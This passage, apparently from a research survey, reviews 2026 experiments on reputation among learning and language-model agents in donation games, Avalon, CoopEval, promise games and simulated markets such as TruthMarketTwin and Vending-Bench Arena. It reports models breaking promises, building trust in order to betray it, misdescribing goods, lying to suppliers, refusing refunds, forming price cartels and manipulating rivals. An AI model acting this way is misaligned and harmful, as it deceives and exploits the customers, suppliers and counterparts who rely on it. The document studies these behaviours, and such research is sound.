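A learning seller's record can also lag behind its conduct. If its share of low-quality deliveries rises steadily from 0 to 40% over 1,000 sales, its lifetime record shows only 20%. Buyers that rely on the lifetime average may also teach the seller to cheat. After 500 honest deliveries, the seller in the earlier example can cheat for 500 rounds before it loses any trust. When δ is 0.99, a loss that distant has little weight, so the seller's training would reward cheating almost as if it had no consequences.

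### Whether learning agents develop reputations on their own

Researchers usually study this question with a donation game, in which one agent can give up a small benefit to provide another with a larger one. Partners change often, so an agent gains from giving only if others treat it better later as a result.

In many experiments, the researchers build in the reputation system. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), for example, each agent has a good or bad label, which a fixed rule updates after every encounter. The agents only have to learn how to act on the labels, but even that can be difficult. A 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues found that agents with public reputation labels didn't learn to cooperate from scratch. The researchers had to add agents with fixed strategies or give the learners an extra reward.

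*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains why reputation is hard to learn. An action changes what observers report, which changes how later partners behave, which eventually changes the agent's reward. Standard methods have to infer this chain from noisy rewards. In tests where the best policy depended on others' reputations, these methods learned to do the same thing every time. In one test, two of them settled on giving almost nothing.

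In Lin and colleagues' method, the agent builds models of how the other agents act and give ratings, then calculates how a change in its behavior would affect its future rewards. In the same test, it earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. When each pair met only once in each role, so that reputation was the only reason to cooperate, it earned 79%. Because the other agents followed fixed rules, this shows that an agent can learn to fit into an existing reputation system, but not that a group of learners would create one.

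Good conduct also wasn't always the best way to fit in. In a version based on the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing two partners that followed a strict reputation rule learned to exploit partners in good standing.

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to rate their neighbours, and an agent's rating affects how much its rewards count in training. Defectors earn more at first, but cooperators overtake them as the ratings improve. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports that reputation can also promote cooperation without rewarding it directly, by changing how much weight agents give to social information as they learn.

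In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2025 design for scaling losses as well as gains. An agent with a good reputation therefore loses more in training when it cooperates with a partner that cheats it.

In a system called COOPER, ten agents learn both how to rate each other and how to act on the ratings, using only the rewards from the game. When all ten used this method, they learned to cooperate, while agents trained with a standard method called PPO ended up defecting. Cooperation fell sharply if agents couldn't share ratings, and never developed if they couldn't update ratings from their own dealings.

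The reputations in COOPER are only partly emergent. The agents work out what the ratings mean, but the designers gave them a place to store ratings, a way to share them and a training penalty for disagreeing with their neighbours. The PPO agents had none of these and developed nothing like reputations.

A learned rating also doesn't necessarily measure honesty. When every agent could share ratings with every other, the agents tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had recently defected against. An outsider who trusted an agent in such a group because of its high rating could be badly wrong.

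Song and colleagues also placed a single COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed strategies. It cooperated at a high rate with those that responded to its reputation, but somewhat less with two that always cooperated. The researchers think the agent had learned to take advantage of these two, but not often enough to damage its reputation with the others.

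## How language-model agents build and read reputations

The learning agents in the previous section developed reputations only when designers gave them a way to store and share ratings. Language models need less help because the text they learn from is full of examples of trust and betrayal, and they can record past conduct in ordinary words. Four experiments published in 2026 had groups of these models play repeated games to see how they use such records.

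### A good name among identical players

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon, a party game of hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three players are loyal and two are saboteurs who know each other. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. The team then carries out the mission in secret. Loyal players always help it succeed, while saboteurs can help or make it fail. The loyal side wins if three of the five missions succeed, unless the saboteurs then identify Merlin, a loyal player who knows who they are.

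After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another to read in later games. In the longest series, the same five players, called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve, played 50 games and cited past behaviour 105 times in their discussions. To measure reputation, Ellawela counted approving words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice received 76 and Eve received 29.

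In the other 30 games, mission teams included the two players with the best reputations 150 times and the two with the worst 103 times, a difference of 46%. Leaders can choose themselves, but the difference was still 38% without those choices.

These reputations did not help predict who was loyal. The game assigned new roles at random each time, so a player who was loyal in one game was no more likely to be loyal in the next. All five players also ran on the same model with the same instructions, and their reputations partly reflected which roles they happened to get. For example, the notes described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was loyal, and never after games in which Bob was a saboteur.

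The experiment is therefore relevant to the assumption that a record stays attached to the agent it describes. Names and records lasted from one game to the next, but what they seemed to predict changed every game. A buyer would make the same mistake by trusting an account because of its past deliveries when its operator picks a new model at random every morning.

Some players noticed the problem. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn a saboteur's role this time, and Eve argued against reusing trusted pairs.

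The notes could still be useful if they showed how each player behaves in each role. In a separate comparison with groups of 5 to 10 players, the saboteurs won 40 of 60 games when players kept notes and 48 of 60 when they didn't. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The notes also included each player's thoughts on its own play, so any benefit may have come from better tactics.

The 46% difference is similarly uncertain because it comes from four players in a single series of games. The players with better reputations may simply have drawn loyal roles more often in the last 30 games.

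### Strangers with records

A seller also deals with buyers that know it only from its record. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate with strangers based on their records. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points.

The agents played four games in which self-interest leads to a worse result for everyone. The trust game is the closest to the running example. An investor decides whether to put more money into a business, and the business decides whether to share the returns. In any single round, the business earns more by keeping everything. The investor gains by investing only if the chance that the business shares is at least 1/2, the same as the buyer's threshold in the running example.

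Tewolde and colleagues compared a single round of each game with several arrangements meant to support cooperation. In one, agents played the same partner repeatedly. In another, they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's last three rounds. A more detailed version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. The other two arrangements relied on commitments instead of trust. Agents could hand their decision to a mediator that followed a published plan, or sign a contract with payments that depended on what each agent did. The agents proposed and voted on the terms.

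The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the six models achieved on average. At 0% everyone defects, and at 100% everyone cooperates.

| | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 9% | 10% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Same partner every round | 89% | 77% | 33% | 36% | 59% |
| New partners, with their records | 67% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 32% |
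| New partners, with their partners' records too | 43% | 36% | 10% | 2% | 23% |
| Mediator | 81% | 83% | 47% | 67% | 70% |
| Contract | 78% | 84% | 88% | 71% | 80% |

Records helped, but only about half as much as a fixed partner did. Impatience doesn't explain the difference, because the agents knew that each round had an 80% chance of leading to another (a δ of 0.8). In the trust game, a business that keeps everything gains 10 once but loses 6 in every later round if nobody invests in it again, so honesty is worthwhile when δ is at least 0.625. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all these arrangements, so the weak results count against the theory's assumption about how agents respond to records.

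One reason is that a clean record did little to win an agent trust. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. This comparison may somewhat understate the value of a clean record, because partners had no history only in the first round, and cooperation may have been declining over the rounds anyway. Defection did lose an agent trust, and the models defected 80% to 100% of the time when a partner had defected.

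Changing partners also makes a defection harder to interpret than it is between two fixed partners, who know the whole history of their dispute. Suppose A cheats someone, and B then refuses to cooperate with A. When C meets B, C can see that B defected against A but not what A had done earlier. If C punishes B, C's next partner may make the same mistake and punish C, so a single cheat can spoil many later meetings. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to cause this, since every agent has to judge other agents' disputes correctly.

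Showing C what A had done should solve this problem, but cooperation fell from 32% to 23% when agents received that information. The cause may be how the models handled the longer histories or how the prompts presented them. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people also tend to judge others by simple records.

The models' written reasoning also differed between the arrangements. With changing partners, 58% of it dealt with uncertainty about what the others intended. Agents with a fixed partner sometimes wrote about repaying good conduct with good conduct, but agents that relied on records did not.

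Competition between models might help. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, agents with a fixed partner reached 99% of the possible gain. The method didn't work for arrangements with changing partners, so the experiment doesn't show whether competition would remove the agents that spoil a reputation system.

### Keeping promises without cooperating

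The agents in CoopEval's reputation tests could cheat only through their actions, because they had no way to make promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added promises to six games in *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then made its real choice in private. The agents then saw all the choices and payoffs and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which they read before the next round. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of 126 combinations of game and group.

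In groups that used only one model, agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their promises. The rate varied by game, from 0% to 62% for Claude, 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2 and 10% to 99% for Llama. A model's honesty in one game was therefore a poor predictor of its honesty in another.

Claude's perfect record came from a game in which everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort anyone made. If the others all make a full effort, an agent does best by doing the same, so Claude had no reason to break its promises.

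Promises changed over time in two other games. In the first, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. In the second, agents choose how many of their five tokens to put into a public pool, which grows by half before they share it.

| Group and game | Promises broken, first round | Promises broken, last round | Average payoff, last round | Payoff if all cooperate | Payoff if all defect |
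|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shared bill | 90% | 92% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Claude, shared bill | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Llama, shared bill | 96% | 98% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2, public pool | 97% | 5% | 5.03 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| Claude, public pool | 100% | 8% | 6.07 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| Llama, public pool | 89% | 90% | 5.21 | 7.50 | 5.00 |

Some groups became much more honest, but this didn't always make them more cooperative. In the shared-bill game, the Claude agents kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly stopped claiming they wouldn't. In the public-pool game, the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents eventually kept more than 90% of their promises, but by then the Claude agents were contributing about two tokens each and the GPT agents almost none.

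Llama agents did the opposite in the shared-bill game, announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They broke nearly every promise, but the others gained from it, so this wasn't manipulation. The agents still gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, even though the group was earning close to its maximum.

Groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents produced the reverse. In the shared-bill game, their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4 as they began to admit that they would order the expensive dish, while each agent kept earning 2.00. The scores measured whether agents did what they had announced, so an agent could score high by openly harming the rest. This qualifies the premise that the reputation worth having is one for honesty, because a counterpart also needs to know what the agent is being honest about.

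GPT-5.2 agents became less honest over the course of one game. Each agent announced whether it would give up a small reward, and at least one had to do so to spare the others a large loss. The agents broke 10% of these promises in the first round and 33% in the last. Shi and colleagues think the agents learned to rely on others to volunteer.

In the groups that broke the most promises, agents had written the deviation into their private plans more than 90% of the time. But a model writes these plans on request, and they may not show what drove its choice.

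It's also unclear whether concern for reputation made any group more honest. An agent might stop lying because nobody believes it any more. The prompts printed in the paper tell agents to maximise their outcome and never mention future rounds, although agents might infer them from the requests for trust scores. An agent that doesn't expect another round has no reason to protect its reputation.

### Showing agents who has lied

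*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents that could see one another's record of truthfulness with groups that couldn't. Twenty agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini played a game of up to 40 turns, each linked to about five neighbours. They built industry and weapons, and could attack a neighbour to take its industry. Industry and weapons used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. Each turn, an agent could announce which neighbour it would attack next, or that it would attack nobody.

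In some runs, each agent saw a summary of how well its neighbours' past announcements had matched their actions. The summaries did not make the agents noticeably more truthful overall. Their announcements were false 44% of the time with a prompt that didn't mention lying, and 65% with one that explicitly allowed it. Most false announcements came from agents that made a threat and didn't carry it out, or named one target and then attacked another.

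Only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements were promises of peace that the agent then broke by attacking. These lies became rarer when agents could see the records, and they were the only kind that the records seemed to discourage.

Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch between an announcement and the next action as a lie. Some may have been changes of plan, since an agent announced its attack a turn ahead and its neighbour might have built more weapons in the meantime.

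The records barely affected lying, but the groups that had them did better. The share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero. The average share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54% when the prompt said nothing about lying, and from 46% to 61% when it allowed lying. The number of attacks hardly changed.

The records may have helped the agents that read them more than they restrained the agents they described. For example, an agent that knows which neighbours make empty threats needs fewer weapons, and weapons can deplete the biosphere. Bhandary and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened.

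The game also gave agents little to lose by being known as liars, because their targets couldn't refuse to be attacked the way a buyer can refuse to trust a seller with a bad record. Reputation can deter manipulation only if the future losses outweigh the gain, and a public record can't ensure that if others have no way to withhold something the agent wants.

Other kinds of disclosure can have different effects. In a separate test with a large biosphere, agents left 57% of it when they knew how much remained and 73% when they didn't. These detailed results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that the information reduced depletion. The instructions also falsely told all the agents that they could restore the biosphere, which may have affected how they treated it.

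### Using other agents' trust

Avalon's saboteurs gave the clearest example of building trust to exploit it. A saboteur can let an early mission succeed so that the other players will choose it again, then make a later mission fail. Ellawela tested how this behavior varies with how much the model reasons before acting, using six games at each of three effort settings. Saboteurs let early missions succeed in none of the six games at low effort, five at medium effort and four at high effort.

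That makes 75% at medium or high effort. The figure was 36% in the 76 other five-player games, all at low effort. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as nine out of twelve against none out of six. But the games weren't independent, because players carried notes from one to the next and a tactic that worked once could spread. The rate was also slightly higher at medium effort than at high effort.

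The saboteurs behaved like Sobel's enemy, who tells the truth until the stakes are high. They were following prompts to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would choose to deceive without being told to. It does show that the model can carry out such a plan, and the model seems to do so more often with more time to think.

Patient saboteurs make good conduct less informative. Suppose a player is 50% sure that a teammate is loyal, and a loyal teammate always helps the mission succeed. If a saboteur would help 36% of the time, one success raises the player's confidence to 74%. If a saboteur would help 75% of the time, one success raises that confidence only to 57%. More capable agents could therefore make it harder for honest ones to prove themselves, which weakens the premise that observers learn fast enough.

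An agent can also misplace its trust when it plays with different models. When a Llama agent shared the restaurant bill with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 a round on average, while they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These gaps lasted for all ten rounds. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing what the others said they would do. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama acts as if announcements were binding, while the other two models don't.

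Their data support this explanation better for GPT-5.2 than for Claude. The GPT agents were deceptive in 79% of rounds and the Claude agents in only 14%, so the Claude agents must usually have announced that they would order the expensive dish. The payoffs imply that the Llama agent still ordered the cheap dish about half the time with Claude and about a third of the time with GPT-5.2. Much of its loss to Claude therefore came from subsidising agents that had told it the truth. The Llama agent's average trust score for the Claude agents even rose from 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five.

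The pattern also depended on the mix of agents. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents. Shi and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for this reversal. In most of the other games, they found much smaller gaps between agents that complied with announcements and those that didn't, so a mixed group's results in one setting may not carry over to another.

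The single Llama agent saw every choice and payoff and had ten rounds to respond, but much of the time it made the same losing choice. Making more of an agent's conduct public helps only if other agents can work out how to respond to it.

### Longer horizons

The games lasted 10 rounds in Shi and colleagues' experiment, 15 in CoopEval and up to 40 in the biosphere game. Avalon's longest series had 50 games, but players got new roles in each one, so no saboteur had to keep up a pretence for longer than one game.

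Runs this short can easily miss occasional cheating. An agent that cheats at random in 5% of rounds has a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without cheating, and an 8% chance of getting through 50. Short runs also can't reveal an agent that would cheat only after 200 rounds of good behavior. The gradual loss of reputation that theory predicts may also take longer than these runs, as it could in the earlier example with noisy reviews.

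The agents also had little history to read. CoopEval showed its agents three rounds. Avalon's players received their last three reviews of their own play and their collected notes on the others. A commercial agent might have a record of thousands of sales, which it would need to summarise or search. These experiments don't test how well models do that, or whether one agent could manipulate another by influencing what goes into the summary.

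Each round of CoopEval and of Shi and colleagues' games offered the same choices and payoffs as the last, so no agent could build up a good record on small deals and then cheat on a large one. The points were also worth nothing outside the games.

In one CoopEval test, Tewolde and colleagues measured how the value of the future affects cooperation. They varied the chance of another round (δ) in a prisoner's dilemma where agents met new partners and saw their records. The models achieved 54% of the possible gain when δ was 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9, even though a higher chance of another round should make a good reputation more valuable. When agents also saw the records of their partners' partners, the results showed no steady trend.

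The scoring may explain part of the fall. A higher δ gives later rounds more weight, so if cooperation fades during the game, the score drops as δ rises even if the agents behave the same way at every δ. The δ values tested are also far below the 0.99 or more that an agent making frequent sales might have. Still, these results are no evidence that language models become more cooperative with strangers as the future matters more.

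## Deception in simulated markets run by language models

Most of those experiments used abstract games with no goods, customers or prices. Other simulations from 2026 put language models in charge of businesses. The agents misdescribed products, refused refunds and broke deals with rivals, sometimes for little or no gain.

### Goods that buyers can't inspect

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, which has ten seller agents and ten buyer agents and lasts ten rounds. All the agents run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so current models may behave differently. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

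A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform fixes the prices, so sellers can cheat only by advertising low-quality products as high-quality.

| | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, described honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, described honestly | $1 | $1 |
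| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |

A cheat earns one and a half times as much per unit as an honest seller, the same ratio as in the running example, but the production budget makes cheating much more tempting than this ratio suggests. Each seller can spend $18 a round, which pays for either four high-quality units and one low-quality unit or nine low-quality units. An honest seller therefore earns at most $17 a round, while one that sells nine low-quality units as high-quality earns $54.

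Suppose buyers noticed every lie and never again paid the high-quality price to a seller that had lied. By lying, a seller would gain $37 at once and lose only $8 in each later round, since it could still earn $9 a round from honest low-quality sales. If buyers still trusted the seller, lying would be profitable from round 6 on, when at most four rounds remain.

In the simulation, sellers lost no sales by lying, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so whatever a seller's ratings were. The sellers' instructions, however, said that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that some goods might not sell. The experiment therefore tests how agents behave when told that ratings may matter, but not whether losing customers would deter them from lying. The researchers plan a version in which buyers can't afford everything.

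The buyers' behaviour was reasonable on average. A buyer gains $4 if a high-quality claim is true and loses $4 if it is false, so buying makes sense if at least half of such claims are true. In the runs that measured profits, more than 80% of them were true. But buyers that could afford every product had no need to choose honest sellers over dishonest ones.

### What sellers planned and what they did

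In each round, the researchers also interviewed every seller about five ways to exploit a rating system. Each question offered an exploitative option and an honest one. The sellers did not remember the interviews.

| Exploitative option | Share of answers choosing it |
|---|---|
| Switch to low quality if this were the final round | 100% |
| Take a new identity after many bad reviews | 63% |
| Sell low quality at the start, before buyers can see any ratings | 43% |
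| Cut prices to build a high rating quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23% |
| Cheat while recent ratings are still hidden | 16% |

These answers are weak evidence of real plans. The question about new identities described every seller as having earned many bad reviews through fraud, whatever its actual record. The question about price cuts described something sellers couldn't do, since the platform set prices. The final-round question was about selling low-quality goods, which isn't deceptive if the seller describes them honestly.

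Sellers carried out some of what they described. In the runs with interviews, they misdescribed about 132 units per run, or 26% of everything they listed, and took a new identity about 11 times.

The sellers' unanimous plan to cheat at the end is less evident in what they did. In the runs that measured profits, the ten sellers together made about 48 low-quality units in the first round and about 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last, when they could have made 90. Their written reasoning about misdescribed goods turned to deception more often in the last three rounds, but low-quality production didn't rise sharply.

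Buyers bought every unit, so a seller that cared only about profit would have misdescribed nine units in every round. Ten such sellers would have earned $5,400 over the game. The actual sellers earned $1,234, less than the $1,700 they could have made honestly.

Most of the shortfall came from money the sellers didn't spend. Their output accounts for only about 64% of the production budget. Taking new identities may also have been wasteful. The instructions allowed one action per round, so a seller that re-entered under a clean record apparently gave up a round of sales to escape ratings that had no effect.

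### Adding staked warranties

In another version of the market, sellers could attach a warranty to a listing by staking money on its description. The stake for a claim of high quality was $8. A buyer that received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and win the stake, turning the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss.

| Average per run | Ratings alone | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
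| Misdescribed units sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality units sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Sellers cheated less, and both sides did better. Most of the improvement came from higher production, since sellers now used about 92% of their budgets. Buyers gained an extra $709. Additional high-quality goods added about $594 and the fall in misdescribed goods added $127, while fewer honest low-quality sales caused a small loss.

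The penalty doesn't fully explain the change in conduct. Warranties were optional, and goods without one sold just as well, so sellers could have kept misdescribing unwarranted goods at no risk. The reported profits also include the full $6 on each of the 14 misdescribed units that remained, which implies buyers never collected a stake on them.

The agents may have expected buyers to avoid goods without a warranty. They may also have responded to the wording of the new rules, which stated the consequences of honest and misleading claims. Their written reasoning focused more on product quality and truthful marketing than on repairing lost trust.

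The researchers then tested whether economic pressure would undo the effect by posting an alarming notice in a channel where the sellers talked to one another.

| Notice to sellers | Misdescribed units, ratings alone | Misdescribed units, ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors are cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

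Warranties made little difference after the notice about a price war, although profits and buyers' gains were still somewhat higher with them. The notice did not change real prices or costs, so the agents had no new financial reason to cheat. Chance could also explain the weaker effect, because the number of misdescribed units varied widely across the five runs.

All three notices were meant to pressure sellers to cheat, yet under ratings alone the sellers misdescribed far fewer goods than the 45.8 in the market without notices. This may be because sellers in that market couldn't talk to each other. Across the three sets of runs with ratings alone, the average number of misdescribed units ranged from about 7 to 132. That spread is larger than the effect of the warranties, so the fall from 45.8 to 14.0 indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. An earlier experiment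 with language-model sellers and human buyers also found that warranties reduced deception.

### Vending machines on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine test, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

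Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells TechCrunch's report on these games. Each agent used a human pseudonym. The agents knew their rivals were AI models, but not which model used which name. They could report problems to "management", which always sent the same automatic reply and never intervened.

In one game, all three were paying $1.50 for a drink. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Reece (2026). Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed rather than committed fraud. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

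Sol deceived its partners, but customers lose nothing when a price cartel breaks down, so the number of broken truces doesn't measure harm to the public. TechRepublic reports that across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, even though it paid far more in refunds over the six games than Opus 5 did. Opus 5's widely quoted balance of $11,182 comes from the single-agent test. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists Sol at $9,619 in that test.

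### What misconduct cost the agents

Refunds were too small to decide the games. Sol paid about $109 in refunds per game, roughly 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 5 refused nearly all requests and saved about $108 per game compared with Sol, but it finished about $400 behind.

Refusing refunds probably didn't drive customers away either. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, recalled from a paper how the simulation works. By the model's account, each product has a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales, none of which depends on how the machine treated earlier customers. If that account is complete, an agent could refuse every refund without losing a sale, and Opus 5 would have been right that there was no clear penalty.

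Breaking a truce provoked only a weak response. At the agreed price of $2.15, each bottle of water earned a profit of 65 cents. After Sol undercut that price and Opus 5 matched it, each bottle earned 64 cents. Sol took all of Opus 5's water sales for a time and then, unless prices fell further, earned one cent less per bottle. To deter Sol, its rivals would have needed to cut prices much further or refuse other deals with it.

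Opus 5 broke an average of nearly two truces per game. It would have had fewer chances to break them if every rival had stopped dealing with it after one betrayal, though it may sometimes have betrayed two rivals at once.

Lying to suppliers could be profitable. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer ordering more than 500 units a month. According to Claude World, it was also buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

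Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about its previous distributor's prices, which it made up by multiplying what it had paid by about 0.79. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. A supplier that can't see the agent's other purchases can't check such claims, so the lies may never be recorded.

### Earlier and later models

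Honesty showed no steady trend across later models. Andon Labs found deception and attempts to gain power over rivals in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports finding no such deception in Opus 4.8, though the model still joined some price cartels. It also earned less than its predecessor.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported a return to the old tactics. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

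Opus 5 took part in price-fixing in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times in its own tests and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol was the first that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers. A buyer or supplier that judged a new model by its predecessor's record would often have been wrong.

The table compares average balances in the single-agent test with each model's reported conduct, which in some cases includes Arena games.

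| Model | Final balance, alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier quotes and joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

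The model with the highest balance never lied, so a model can do very well in this test without lying. The table doesn't show that honesty increases earnings, because the models also differ in how well they set prices, manage stock and find suppliers. A model that lied might have earned less if it had stopped lying and changed nothing else.

In September's Arena games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three lied to suppliers, and none colluded.

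### Experts whose customers can't judge the work

Doctors, mechanics and financial advisers often know better than their customers what the customers need. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Four experts set prices, and each of four customers chose one expert or none.

Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A customer whose treatment worked gained 10 minus the price, and one who stayed away got 1.6. Experts could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

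Each market ran for 16 rounds. In half of the markets, the experts kept the same labels throughout, so a customer could remember who had cheated it. The customer couldn't see how an expert had treated anyone else. All the agents knew which round was the last, so the standard theory predicts that reputation will make no difference.

Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' instructions. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a big problem, with results from an earlier experiment on people for comparison.

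| Experts | Customers can't recognise experts | Customers can recognise experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| AI, no stated objective | 100% | 87% |
| AI, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| AI, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| AI, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

A single line of instructions changed the AI experts' conduct far more than the chance to build a reputation did. Reputation helped somewhat when the experts had no stated objective, but it didn't stop the self-interested ones at all. Letting customers verify which treatment they had received didn't help much. The experts with no stated objective still gave the cheap treatment for at least 99% of big problems, whether or not customers could recognise individual experts.

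The customers didn't punish cheating effectively. They could see from their own payoffs when a treatment had failed, but they mostly chose experts with low prices. Experts that attracted any customers served about three of the four on average, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment.

Choosing the cheapest expert makes sense if all of them cheat. But if no expert treats big problems properly, a treatment is worth only 5 on average, so a customer should stay out of the market whenever the price is above 3.4. When experts were self-interested and customers could recognise them, customers paid an average of 4.1. They could have done better by leaving the market, even without finding an honest expert.

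Reputation seemed to have opposite effects on customers' total income. When customers could recognise experts, income rose from $103 to $184 if the experts had no stated objective, but fell from $160 to $55 if the experts were self-interested.

Much of that reversal may be due to luck. For self-interested experts, the reported prices, cheating rates and customer incomes are consistent only if about 52% of customers had big problems when they could recognise experts, and about 31% did when they couldn't. If half had big problems in every market, these experts' customers would have earned about $67 when they could recognise experts and $79 when they couldn't. Customers of experts with no stated objective would have earned about $71 and $41, respectively. On these figures, reputation helps customers when experts have no stated objective and makes little difference when experts are self-interested.

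### Why agents cheated for so little

The best explanation for why a bad reputation didn't deter these agents is that their records had little effect on their trade. TruthMarketTwin's buyers bought from everyone, Vending-Bench's customers apparently didn't react to refused refunds, and Erlei and Meub's customers kept returning to experts that cheated them. When cheating loses an agent almost no trade, even a tiny gain is enough to make it worthwhile. This explains why agents might refuse a small refund, but not why they would choose a kind of cheating that gained them nothing.

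A fixed end date also weakens reputation, but it explains the timing of the cheating less well. Sellers in TruthMarketTwin made more low-quality goods in the first round than in any other, and Sol undercut its partners as soon as they agreed to its price. Foreseeing the end can in theory undermine honesty from the first round, but TruthMarketTwin's sellers described most of their goods honestly, and agents that reasoned this way would have misdescribed everything.

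Instructions had a large effect in Erlei and Meub's markets. TruthMarketTwin told each seller that its only objective was to maximise profit, and Vending-Bench scored models on money alone. But Erlei and Meub's experts cheated almost as much with no stated objective as when they were told to maximise their own payoff, though their prompts reminded them that they had no legal duty to solve the customer's problem, which may have encouraged cheating. Models given the same task in Vending-Bench also behaved very differently from one another, so training must account for part of the difference.

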